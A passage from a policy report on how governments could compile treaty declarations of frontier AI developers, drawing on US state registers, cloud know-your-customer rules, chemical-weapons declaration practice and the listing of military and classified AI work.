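The state registers could also disappear. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order to combat state regulation of AI (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but Congress can override state laws (known as pre-emption).

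A US House draft from June 2026 would require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the federal government and bar states from regulating the development of frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. In September, Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, and stopping states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a republished Reuters report, adds that President Trump suggested he would not sign new rules.

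Anthropic then circulated its own bill, which would override some state laws, including California's. Congress had not passed any AI law by mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. In late November, New York still expected companies to register by 1 January.

Federal pre-emption of state laws could help or hurt an actor declaration. One federal register would suit a treaty far better than three state registers, because the federal government would have to make the declaration. But if a federal law removed New York's register and required only incident reports, officials would learn only the names of developers that had reported an incident. The House draft seems closer to the second outcome.

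### Proposals for more disclosure

Newer American proposals focus more on what happens inside companies. DiMolfetta (*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 26 October 2026) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants developers to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. These disclosures would cover the small AI-run experiments that training thresholds miss.

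The same group proposed in May that the government screen frontier models before release and withhold contracts from companies that fail. Its requirements would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models, or earn at least $500 million a year from AI, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. A start-up with no sales would therefore be covered if it spent enough, although New York's revenue test leaves it out.

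The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, wants companies to publish more about how AI is advancing and how much of their own research they have automated, but it opposes a legal duty to do so (Fist, Khan and colleagues, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*). It would limit legal mandates to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how a model should behave.

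They are cautious because they are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm, so they look for measures that would do little damage if the danger proved exaggerated. A register of developers seems to qualify easily, since it places almost no burden on companies and doesn't slow their work. It would also save time if the government later needed to act quickly. However, voluntary publication would not produce such a register, because the companies with the most to hide could publish nothing.

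Fist and Khan's survey of pending legislation includes two bills that would cover unreleased models. The FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, would have developers send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks of internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would require reports on internal models in certain cases, such as when a model has shown without prompting that it can materially speed up AI research.

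Another House bill would have the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, set disclosure rules that cover, among other things, the computing used to train a model. It would exempt fully open-source models, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on 'black box' AI foundation models*. This exemption may be reasonable for consumer protection, since outsiders can examine an open model. It would be a mistake for an actor list, because a company that gives its models away may have as many chips and researchers as one that sells them.

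### Who escapes the existing laws

The most worrying gap is models that a company trains but never releases. China's generative AI rules don't apply to them, and the EU's apply only once a provider places a model on the market, which in some cases includes using it internally to provide a service. California's and New York's laws do better because they define a developer by the training it does, and New York's registration duty applies to developing a model as well as selling it. A large company with a secret model should therefore be on New York's list, although its entry would not mention the model.

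A company with revenue below $500 million that keeps its model secret has no duty to register or to send summaries of internal risks, and it has no report to publish because it has not released the model. It would have to contact the state only after a safety incident, and it might not be penalized for failing to do so. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its million-dollar penalties apply only to large developers. California's penalty clause has the same limit.

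California's legislators knowingly left out smaller companies. They accepted in their findings that such companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law. The revenue test includes affiliates' revenue, so a laboratory with no sales of its own still counts as large if its group earns enough. But the test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so a company that grows quickly in 2027 would not have to register until 2028, by which time it might have trained several models.

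The exemptions for research are less serious for now. New York exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research, as well as Empire AI, a state-supported computing consortium. The AI Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. Few universities could afford a training run large enough for these laws to cover, but more would cross a threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents. A treaty's implementing law should not exempt research, or should at most exempt it from the heavier duties, since a university can fill in a form as easily as a company can.

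New York's Act defines a "person" as an individual or a non-governmental body, so it would exclude government laboratories even without its revenue test. Those laboratories, and the national-security exemptions in other laws, need separate treatment.

All these laws also rely on companies to decide whether they are covered. If a developer calculates that its computing is just below the threshold, it files nothing, and officials may never learn that it made the calculation. California requires its Department of Technology to consider whether outsiders could verify that a developer is covered when it recommends changes to the definitions.

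One remedy would be to let the national authority send a short questionnaire to any company it chose and require an answer, even if the answer was no. The Defense Production Act's survey power works much like this. A company that failed to file could claim that it had misunderstood the threshold, but that claim would be harder to make for a company that had signed a false answer. The authority would still need some idea of whom to ask, so the questionnaire would work best for catching companies that officials already half suspected.

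### Cost and trade secrets

Companies and their political allies object to the cost of reporting, especially of reporting several times. Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the House draft, warned of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" that would hold American companies back against China. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of her state's bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 brought New York's law close to California's.

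That alignment partly addresses the complaint. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws as substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard. They still differ on points such as the deadline for reporting incidents and whether audits are required, so a company has to track these differences.

Cost is a much stronger objection to audits and safety frameworks than to registration. A developer already knows its name, owners and addresses, and it can probably work out its total computing for the year from its bills and internal records. Registered developers in New York must also pay a proportionate share of the cost of the office that administers the law. Because only about ten companies share that bill, it may cost them more than the paperwork, but each has at least half a billion dollars in revenue. Under a treaty with a lower threshold, it would be fairer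 for the government to pay for the office.

Trade secrets are a more serious objection. A name gives away very little, but a rival could learn something from a developer's total computing or its plans for the next six months. The state laws let developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, provided they explain the redaction where they can and keep the full version for five years. The laws also exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risks from the states' public-records laws.

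Fist and Khan consider the commercial and geopolitical risks manageable. They argue that most leading developers in the US and China probably already understand the general technical measures behind progress in AI, so publishing them would not change the balance between the two countries. They accept that some recent breakthroughs may be unsuitable for publication. Their argument seems right for general science, but less so for a company's computing plans, which its competitors can only guess at. Reporting in broad ranges, as chemical companies do, would reduce the commercial risk.

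Confidentiality reassures companies, but a law that lets officials share reports only with other domestic agencies may bar them from sending those reports to a treaty body, even one that would keep them confidential. New York's published list avoids this problem because anyone can read it, but it contains hardly any information about scale. An implementing law would therefore have to name the treaty body as a permitted recipient and specify which facts officials may send it. Legislators should settle this before companies begin to report, because a company that gave its figures in confidence would have good grounds to object if the government later sent them abroad.

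## Compiling the national list

Companies report only if they know about the reporting law and obey it. A national authority that wants a complete declaration also has to find the companies that don't report, work out which names belong to the same organisation, and combine the results in one document. Chemical declarations are the best model for most of this work, and a US proposal on cloud customers helps with some of the rest. Nobody has compiled such a list for AI, so several of the steps are inferred.

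| Step | Task | Precedent or inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect candidate names | Company, customs and licence records for chemicals; cloud, grant and electricity records are inference |
| 2 | Send each candidate a questionnaire | Chemical authorities' power to demand information |
| 3 | Match names that refer to the same organisation | Inference |
| 4 | Trace who owns and controls each one | US cloud proposal, for customers only |
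| 5 | Put each entry on the state or non-state list | Inference from nuclear rules |
| 6 | Have officers certify the answers and the list | US cloud proposal, for company reports; certifying the list is inference |
| 7 | Submit the list and answer queries | Chemical declarations |
| 8 | Update it | Chemical declarations |

### Finding candidates

A single office rarely holds all the records. In the US, the Commerce Department reviews and compiles chemical companies' declarations. The State Department, which is the national authority, forwards them to the OPCW with those of the Defense Department and other agencies, according to the government's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* (2025). France divides the work among several ministries. The OPCW's *Model Decree on the Establishment of a National Authority* (2008), a template for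 governments, suggests a board with seats for customs, the police, a university and the chamber of commerce. The decree would also let the authority demand relevant information from any person or company. An AI authority would need the same power, and its board should probably include the energy regulator and the agencies that fund research.

Company reports are a starting point for the list, but existing ones may not be enough. American officials could not reuse the reports that chemical companies filed under environmental law, because these omitted some relevant chemicals and left out companies that only processed or consumed those chemicals. New York's register of AI developers would have similar gaps, since it covers only the largest companies and contains no figures for computing.

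Customs records can identify importers of AI chips if the codes on customs forms are specific enough. The 33 most traded chemicals under the Chemical Weapons Convention got their own codes in 2017, according to OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017). Without their own codes, AI chips may look like any other computer parts in the records. According to the survey, customs officials may also lack a legal mandate to share their data with the national authority. Sales records may not identify who uses the chips, because the buyer may be a server maker or a reseller.

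Electricity connections are most useful for finding big sites. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 100,000 of them draw 140 megawatts. Few sites other than data centres and heavy industrial plants need that much. But 1,000 of them draw only 1.4 megawatts, no more than many factories. The authority would find the building's owner this way, but would still have to ask who the tenants were.

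Public grants and contracts are probably the cheapest source, since the government already has the records. Officials should include awards of free chip time as well as money.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes using customs, energy and financial records to catch states that break a treaty. It also lists ways to evade each method, such as using older or locally made chips, placing a data centre inside a power plant and paying through shell companies. A government compiling its own list has an advantage because it can order companies to hand over records, but a determined company could evade it in the same ways.

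The authority should question more organisations than it expects to declare. The UK government requires every producer, importer and exporter of Schedule 3 chemicals to supply basic figures, whatever the volume. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations (*15 C.F.R. Part 710*), some companies report only their imports and exports, and the government does not send their individual details to the OPCW. An AI authority could similarly question anyone who uses more than 100 H100-equivalents but declare only those above the treaty's threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1,000, and a developer rents 400 chips from each of three cloud companies. Each provider's figure is below the threshold, but the authority can add the three and find that the developer uses 1,200.

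### Customer checks by cloud companies

Banks must establish who their customers are under rules known as "know your customer". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would extend the idea to cloud companies. The department published it in January 2024 and had not made it final by March 2025. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, an American cloud company would have to obtain:

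- the customer's legal name and every other name it does business under
- its main place of business, the country whose law created it, and the places where it will use the service
- its beneficial owners, meaning any individual who owns or controls at least 25% of it or has substantial control over it
- its means of payment, contact details and the internet addresses from which it logs in

The cloud company would have to verify the customer's identity and have a procedure for refusing, restricting or closing accounts that it could not verify. It would also have to make its foreign resellers run the same checks.

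The proposal includes a separate duty to report training. A cloud company would have to tell the department within 15 days of learning of a deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would give the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations and the expected start and end dates. The duty would also apply to a cloud company that invested in a foreign developer partly with computing credits, if it had reason to believe that the developer would use them for such training. This is a sensible addition because such a deal may never appear in the sales figures.

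A treaty would require changes to these rules. The proposal exempts accounts whose customers and owners are all American, so the government would learn about a Canadian start-up but not about OpenAI. Cloud companies would have to keep records for two years after an account closed, which is too short if developers must stay on the list for three years after their last large-scale work. A cloud company may know only how many chips its customers rent and for how long, not what they compute, so the authority should ask providers for chip-hours and customers about training.

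### From names to a signed list

Once the authority has its candidates, it should send one questionnaire to each corporate group and ask the parent company to answer for all its subsidiaries. The questions should cover total computing, where the chips are, who pays for them and who decides what to train.

The wording of a declaration form matters because companies that misunderstand it can add false entries as well as omit true ones. OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) describes plants that declared themselves chemical producers although they only mixed purchased ingredients. Such errors have caused a large proportion of the unnecessary inspections in that part of the industry. Similarly, a bank might declare itself an AI developer because it runs a chatbot. American officials tested their chemical forms on companies in advance, then added clearer definitions, flow charts and a telephone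 hotline.

Matching names is hard because a developer may use its trading name in a grant application, a subsidiary's name in a cloud contract and its importer's name on a customs form. Company registration numbers help, as does the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that many firms need in order to trade in financial markets. If officials fail to connect two names, a developer with 1,500 chips may look like two companies with 900 and 600, and both will stay off the list. If they wrongly merge two companies, one of them will be missing from the list. An official should therefore check any match that determines whether an actor crosses the threshold.

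Tracing ownership requires more than multiplying percentages. Suppose a woman owns 60% of a holding company that owns 40% of a developer:

0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24

Her indirect share is 24%, just under the 25% line in the US proposal. But she controls the holding company and therefore its entire 40% stake, so the words "owns or controls" should cover her. The US definition of a beneficial owner includes only individuals, so a cloud company's records could list her but not the holding company. The authority should record both, because it needs to know the companies in between to work out which developers belong to the same group.

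The authority then puts each actor on the state or non-state list according to who controls its work. A government site run by a private contractor would go on the state list. The US treats chemical sites the same way, counting a site as a government facility if the government owns or leases it. A private developer that gets a minority of its funding from a government grant would go on the non-state list, with the grant noted in its entry.

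A company officer should certify that the company's answers are "true, correct, and complete", the wording in the US cloud proposal. The official who signs the national list can't honestly promise that nobody is missing, so it would be better for the official to certify the search, stating which records staff checked, when they checked them and how many questionnaires went unanswered. The treaty body could then compare searches across countries.

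The treaty body will have questions about the lists states submit. OPCW members have agreed to answer most queries about their declarations within 90 days. If a query affects whether a site is open to inspection, the secretariat sends a reminder after 60 days and informs the Executive Council if there is no reply after 90. An AI treaty needs a shorter deadline because a developer can finish a large training run within a month. A state with no actors to declare should have to say so, as OPCW members do by ticking "no" on a checklist, so that nobody mistakes a late declaration for an empty one.

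### A model entry

Suppose Alder, a company in State A, owns Birch, a subsidiary in State B. Birch trains a model on 4,000 H100-equivalents that it rents all year from Cedar, a cloud company in State C. A grant from State A's government pays for 30% of the computing. Birch's entry might look like this:

| Field | Birch's entry | Reason for the field |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent number | B-0042 | Stays the same if the company changes its name or owner |
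| Names | Birch Models, formerly Birch Labs | Helps other states to match their records |
| Seat and main office | Registered in State B; most staff in State A | An inspector may find nobody at the registered address |
| Owners and controllers | Alder (State A), 100% | Connects companies in the same group |
| List | Non-state | Settles in advance whose conduct it is |
| Public money | State A's government, 30% of computing | Records a link that the choice of list would hide |
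| Kind of work | Trains general-purpose models | Separates developers from compute providers |
| Capacity used | 1,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents, yearly average | Gives the scale but not the exact figure |
| Training in the past year | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP | Shows how much of the capacity may have gone on training |
| Location of chips | Cedar's data centre, State C | Allows a check against the register of chip clusters |
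| Status | Continuing | Explains why an actor has joined or left the list |
| Contact | Compliance office | Gives the treaty body somewhere to send questions |

The status field, which is easy to overlook, should show whether an AI developer has fallen below the threshold and name any successor. When a chemical plant vanishes from a country's declaration, the OPCW can't tell whether its output fell below the threshold or somebody forgot to include it, so it recommends that states also list plants that have fallen below the threshold but that others would expect to see.

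Each field needs its own confidentiality mark. The OPCW's forms have a column for this. State B could then let the treaty body publish Birch's name while restricting access to the entry for its capacity.

The entry should leave out model weights, code and training methods, because they are the things most worth stealing and inspectors can examine them on site if the treaty allows it. Payment details and internet addresses help a cloud company catch impostors, but the treaty body has no use for them. The names of a developer's customers would lengthen the entry without showing who trains models. A danger rating would make a routine listing look like an accusation, and governments would argue over every rating. Staff numbers are unreliable because a company can change them overnight by moving people to a contractor.

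### One developer in three states

The treaty's rule for jurisdiction determines which state must declare Birch. In this example, Alder trains nothing itself and Cedar's owners are in State C.

| Rule | State A declares | State B declares | State C declares | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Nobody | Birch | Cedar | Birch can move its seat to a state outside the treaty |
| Location of the chips | Nobody | Nobody | Birch and Cedar | Birch can spread its computing over several states |
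| Control | Birch | Nobody | Cedar | A developer with no controlling owner may have no declaring state |
| All three at once | Birch | Birch | Birch and Cedar | Three entries for one developer |

Going by place of incorporation makes it clear which state should list a company, because a company is normally incorporated in only one. But Birch may have little more than a postal address in State B, whose officials would have to ask about staff in one foreign country and chips in another.

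A location rule puts the duty on the state that can most easily inspect the chips. However, if Birch rented 800 chips in each of five states, none of those states would find a developer above the 1,000-chip threshold, even though Birch would be using 4,000 in total.

Under a control rule, State A can order Alder to answer for Birch. The rule works well for a wholly owned subsidiary but poorly for a start-up whose many investors each hold a small stake.

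Applying all three rules closes most of these gaps but produces duplicates. If the treaty body simply added up the declarations, it would count 12,000 H100-equivalents instead of 4,000.

The grant also complicates the list, because nuclear rules require a state to declare research that it funds anywhere in the world. If an AI treaty copied this requirement, State A might put Birch on its state list while State B put it on its non-state list, and both would be following the rules.

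A reasonable solution, though no existing treaty uses it for AI, is for State B, where Birch is incorporated, to submit the full entry and for States A and C to submit short cross-references with Birch's permanent number. State A would identify itself as the home of the parent company and the source of the grant, and State C would identify itself as the host of the chips. If State B were outside the treaty, State A would submit the full entry, and if State A were outside it too, State C would. The treaty body would then have only one full entry to count, and it could tell from the cross-references if State B had left Birch out.

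They would also produce false alarms. The OPCW has long found that exporting and importing states report different amounts for the same trade in chemicals. The causes include confusion over units, shipments that leave in December and arrive in January, and different ideas of what counts as an import. Members agreed on voluntary definitions in 2008, but when the OPCW reviewed the mismatches for 2015, differences in national practice were still the most common cause. States B and C could easily disagree about Birch if one counted the chips Birch had reserved and the other counted those it had switched on. The treaty should therefore define "use" for everyone before the first declarations are due.

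### Joint ventures, universities and other awkward cases

Joint ventures can keep large chip holdings off the list. Suppose one company has 600 chips, another has 700, and their joint venture has 800. None of the three exceeds the 1,000-chip threshold. If the authority adds the venture's chips to each parent's total, the parents have 1,400 and 1,500, and both go on the list. The venture should then have its own entry, and its 800 chips should appear only there so that they aren't counted twice.

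A university is a single legal body, but its laboratories may know little about one another's work. The UK National Authority already gathers chemical data from universities as well as companies. For AI, a university should have one entry that combines its laboratories' computing and names the responsible department. If its researchers use a national supercomputer, the operator should appear as a compute provider. A university should be on the state list if a ministry chooses its research, but not just because it receives public funding, since that would include most of the world's universities.

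A workable rule is to put a company on the state list if the government owns more than half of it, appoints most of its board or decides what it trains. A 10% stake held by a sovereign wealth fund would normally meet none of these conditions, so the company would stay on the non-state list, with the stake recorded under owners. If control is unclear, the state list is the safer default because it commits the government to answering for the company.

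Shell companies are harder to list accurately, since their purpose may be to conceal the owner. Cloud companies' payment and login records are probably the best way to find out who controls a shell company. If the authority can't find out, it should list the shell company by name and mark the controller as unknown. Leaving the company off the list until the investigation ended would benefit the owners who were best at hiding.

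Open collaborations may have no legal seat. BigScience, a group of about a thousand researchers, trained its BLOOM model on a French public supercomputer in 2022. The run took roughly 4 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the 10²³ suggested as a training condition. But the chips were equivalent to only about 120 H100s, so the group would have stayed off the list. A future project might combine 40 chips at each of 50 sites, for a total of 2,000, but no site would reach even the lower limit of 100 for a questionnaire. Whoever distributes the training code and combines the results should be the declared actor, and the state where most of that work takes place should submit the entry. If the group has deliberately spread this work too, the authority may have to rely on the group's public announcements.

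### How often to update

The chemical system combines annual declarations with short-notice reports of new activities. The MIRI draft would require states to update their chip registers at least every 90 days. A third option is to require a notice for each important event. The table assumes that events fall evenly across the year, that states file at the deadline and that there are 150 actors worldwide.

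| Update | Deadline | Delay before the treaty body learns of a change | Entries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 90 days after the year ends | 90 to 455 days, about nine months on average | 150 |
| Every 90 days | 30 days after each period ends | 30 to 120 days, 75 on average | About 600 |
| Event-driven | 15 days after the event | Up to 15 days | 50, if a third of actors have one event a year |

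Annual updates are too slow for AI companies. Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) registered as a company in March 2023 and released its first Grok chatbot that November. An annual list on the chemical timetable would not have included it until the end of March 2024, a year after it registered. In March 2025 it merged with X, Musk's social media company. Under the chemical rules, a change in a plant's owner can wait until the next regular declaration. That makes sense for a factory, which stays where it is, but when an AI company changes owner, the state responsible for it may change too.

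Event-driven notices are quick, but they depend on companies and officials remembering to send them. The OPCW reports that states often declare extra chemical work late, and that in many cases it learns of the work only through the next annual declaration or an inspection. If no notice arrives, the treaty body can't tell whether nothing has happened or somebody forgot to send one.

It would be better to combine annual replacement of the list, "no changes" forms and 90-day updates than to rely on one of them. States would replace the whole list once a year, as the OPCW encourages them to do for ordinary chemical plants. When a state updates its plants one at a time, a closed plant stays on the list until somebody asks for its removal, and inspectors may travel to a site that has stopped work. Companies with nothing new to report could sign a short "no changes" form, which the US already uses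 for part of its chemical industry. States would update capacity and chip locations every 90 days, on the same dates as the chip register, because comparing figures from different dates would produce more false mismatches.

A 15-day notice would apply when a developer crosses the threshold, moves its legal seat, changes control or closes down. A start-up that begins with 5,000 H100-equivalents reaches a yearly average of 1,000 after 73 days, so notice of it would arrive within three months of its first day of work. The notice should also cover the transfer of most of a developer's research staff or computing. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the leaders and most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, without buying the company. Inflection kept its name, seat and owners, so a rule that covered only mergers would have missed the move.

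## Declaring government and classified work

A national authority can send a company a questionnaire and share most of the answers. This is harder with an intelligence agency or a nuclear weapons laboratory, because its managers may outrank the officials asking the questions and its answers may be state secrets. Yet these are probably the declarations that other states most want to see.

### What would have to go on the list

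Most of the public evidence comes from the US. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to speed up science with AI. His order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project and calls for a single AI platform that draws on federal scientific data. The platform must meet strict security requirements, including classification rules, according to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. Jamison's *The Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the programme brings together the department's 17 national laboratories, and that the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for US nuclear warheads, will work on classified AI development.

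By October 2026 the programme had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Most of these are probably too small for an actor declaration, but some of the laboratories' computers are not. Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, has a supercomputer called Venado with 2,560 chips of roughly H100 speed. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado for the three weapons laboratories, under a plan to move the machine to a classified network. Under the threshold suggested earlier, a developer must average more than 1,000 H100-equivalents of AI work over a year. Venado would reach that if AI took up about 39% of its time:

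1,000 ÷ 2,560 ≈ 0.39

To count as developers, the laboratories would also have to train models, not just run OpenAI's finished one. Outsiders can't tell how much they do of each. In October 2025 the department announced plans for a machine at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, with 100,000 of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. That is equivalent to more than 200,000 H100s, so size will be less of a question there.

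The Defense Department mostly buys its advanced models. In mid-2025 it gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The full $200 million would rent about 11,400 H100 chips for a year at $2 an hour each, a plausible price, so a company that spent a tenth of it on computing would pass 1,000 chips on that contract alone. Some models reach the armed forces through other contractors. Anduril works with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft and Lockheed Martin with Meta, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) mentions Wall Street Journal reports that the department used Anthropic's Claude, through a contract with Palantir, in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

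Models for secret work need chips on classified networks, and cloud companies supply many of those chips. In November 2025 Amazon said it would spend up to $50 billion on about 1.3 gigawatts of new capacity for US government customers, partly in its data centres for secret and top-secret work. At the 1.4 kilowatts per H100 assumed earlier, 1.3 gigawatts would run more than 900,000 H100s. Amazon did not say how much of the new capacity would be for classified work.

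There is less public evidence on China. The state backs several large laboratories, such as Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which trained a language model with Huawei in 2021 on 2,048 of Huawei's AI chips. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence have released many models. All three publish their research and would be easy to list. The People's Liberation Army announces some of its purchases in tender notices, and the winners include universities and private companies as well as state-owned arms makers. Some notices from 2025 mention DeepSeek's models. But the army doesn't publish notices for secret purchases, and a notice for a finished system may include nothing about the computing it required.

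A computing threshold would leave out some military work in both China and the United States. In 2024 researchers from several Chinese institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Science, described a military chatbot they had built on Llama, a model that Meta gives away. Adapting a model like that takes very few chips, and so does connecting Claude to an American military unit's maps. An actor declaration would show which government bodies can build large models, but not everyone who uses AI in war.

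### Why contractors blur the line

Contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories. The government owns Los Alamos, but the people who design warheads there work for Triad National Security, a company formed by Battelle, the University of California and Texas A&M University.

Genesis mixes public and private work even more. The department has partnered with Microsoft, Google, AMD, Anthropic, OpenAI and NVIDIA, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that the first year's projects involved more than 70 institutions and $2.5 billion in computing and technology from partners. The teams usually keep their inventions, while the government gets the right to use them. A test based on public funding, like the one in the nuclear Additional Protocol, depends on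 whether the state pays for the research. Under Genesis, a company may be paying for the state's research, so the declaration should record both what the state contributes to companies and what they contribute to the state.

Civilian agencies also rely on contractors. Brookings found that contractors, alone or with government staff, had built around 63% of the about 1,600 government uses of AI in 2025 for which agencies gave details. Contractors were involved in 72% of the fully deployed uses.

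Under the control rule suggested earlier, Los Alamos clearly belongs on the state list. OpenAI does not, because a defence contract gives the government control over only a small part of the company's work. But suppose OpenAI trains a special model for the Defense Department. If that work appears only in OpenAI's entry, the government's role is hidden among the company's commercial work. Nobody declares the work at all if OpenAI leaves it out because it is the department's project and the department leaves it out because a company did the training.

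The ministry that orders a model should therefore declare the project on the state list and name the contractor, while the company keeps its own entry on the private list. A project that passes through several organisations, as Claude did through Palantir, would then have one body responsible for declaring it. The company's entry should note that the company also does government work, so that readers don't mistake its commercial computing for its total.

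Governments will also argue about what counts as state control. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support intelligence work, so American officials could claim that every Chinese developer belongs on the state list. Chinese officials could reply that the US Defense Production Act lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other orders. The test should be what a government actually directs, because governments have legal powers over almost every company, and counting those powers as control would leave the private list nearly empty.

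### What current law leaves out

Existing AI laws would help a national authority very little with this work. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". A private contractor therefore gets the same exemption as a ministry. The article also does not affect member states' powers over national security.

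Because of the word "exclusively", some dual-use work still falls under the law. A developer that sells one model to both hospitals and an army must comply for the civilian product, and must notify the European Commission if the model crosses the threshold for systemic risk. If the developer trains a separate model only for the army, the Commission will probably never hear of it. The exemption covers AI systems, while the duty to notify concerns models. This difference may not matter much in practice, because the duty depends on placing the model on the market, and a ministry's private model may never be placed there.

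The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a human-rights treaty that opened for signature in September 2024, takes a similar approach. Article 3 covers public authorities and private actors working on their behalf, including contractors, but it excludes national defence entirely. States also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law and the state's own democratic institutions. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also excluded, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A secret military model still in training would be exempt on all three grounds.

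These exemptions are understandable in a law on product safety or a treaty on human rights, and governments might not have accepted either text without them. In a treaty about who can build advanced AI, they would leave out the actors that the other parties worry about most. So an AI treaty would need its own rule for defence work, and each government would need to order its ministries to answer the national authority. In the EU, the member states would have to give that order themselves, because the Commission has no authority over their armies.

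### How well governments list their own AI

Since 2020, the US has required its agencies to list their uses of AI. The results are a fair test of whether a government knows how it uses AI. Agencies report their "use cases" to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). A use case is a particular purpose for which an agency develops, buys or uses AI. The Defense Department has kept a separate inventory.

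| Inventory | Reported | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian agencies, 2022 | About 1,200 uses at 20 agencies | Defense Department |
| Government-wide, 2023 | About 700 uses at 21 agencies | Defense and intelligence |
| Government-wide, 2024 | 2,133 uses at 41 agencies | Defense and intelligence |
| Government-wide, 2025 | 3,611 uses | Defense, intelligence, national security systems and most basic and applied research |
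| Defense Department, April 2021 | 685 projects | Classified projects, and any paid for from the operations and maintenance budget |

Even the growth rate is uncertain. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105% over 2024, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives nearly 70%. They agree about 2025 but start from different totals for the year before. Government Executive uses 1,757, and an earlier report by FedScoop put the final figure at 2,133:

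3,611 ÷ 1,757 ≈ 2.06

3,611 ÷ 2,133 ≈ 1.69

They also disagree about who reported. Government Executive counts 56 agencies and Brookings 41.

Some of the growth came from changes in reporting. The space agency NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425 in a year, but a spokeswoman told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much. The agency had started to include research that it previously left out. The totals in an actor declaration could jump in the same way if a ministry changed its definition of research, and a rival might mistake the jump for a military build-up.

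The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has checked some of these lists. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers 23 civilian agencies, of which 20 reported uses of AI. Only five of the 20 gave comprehensive information. The other 15 left gaps or made errors, such as failing to record whether a use was still at the planning stage, and two agencies listed things they later decided were not AI.

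The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory until March 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026). For three years its officials believed they had nothing to report. In 2024 they had an internal list but did not publish it, partly because of missing documentation and staff turnover. None of this was secret, and nobody seems to have intended to deceive.

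The Defense Department's record matters more for a treaty. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit of AI for weapons, says the department built its first inventory by analysing budget documents. The inventory listed 232 projects in the Army, 215 in the Navy, 80 in the Air Force and Space Force, 33 in the Marine Corps and 125 elsewhere. Officials left out classified projects and those in the operations and maintenance budget because computers could not read the relevant documents. They expected to find more projects in that budget but could not estimate how many. The documents they analysed often did not show what a project was for or how much of its cost went on AI.

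A broader audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), recorded the department's promise to address these gaps in later versions. GAO has since accepted that the department has a plan for its inventory, but this doesn't mean the inventory is complete. The department also could not say which positions needed AI skills or who belonged to its AI workforce, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Failing to Properly Identify AI Workforce*.

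These failures probably make the task look harder than it would be. The inventories cover thousands of small uses, including software that drafts letters, whereas an actor declaration would cover a few dozen government bodies at most. A department may know where its supercomputers are even if it can't produce a full count of its chatbots. But officials could not copy the inventories into a declaration, because they have no field for chips or for the amount of computing used in training. The exclusions also apply to the agencies that a treaty most needs to cover.

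A few of the rules are worth copying. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires an agency that uses no AI to say so publicly. If part of an entry is secret, the agency may hide only that part, and it may not withhold an entry to avoid embarrassment or conceal a violation of the law. When an agency exempts secret uses from safety rules, it must still publish how many such uses there are and how many rules it has waived.

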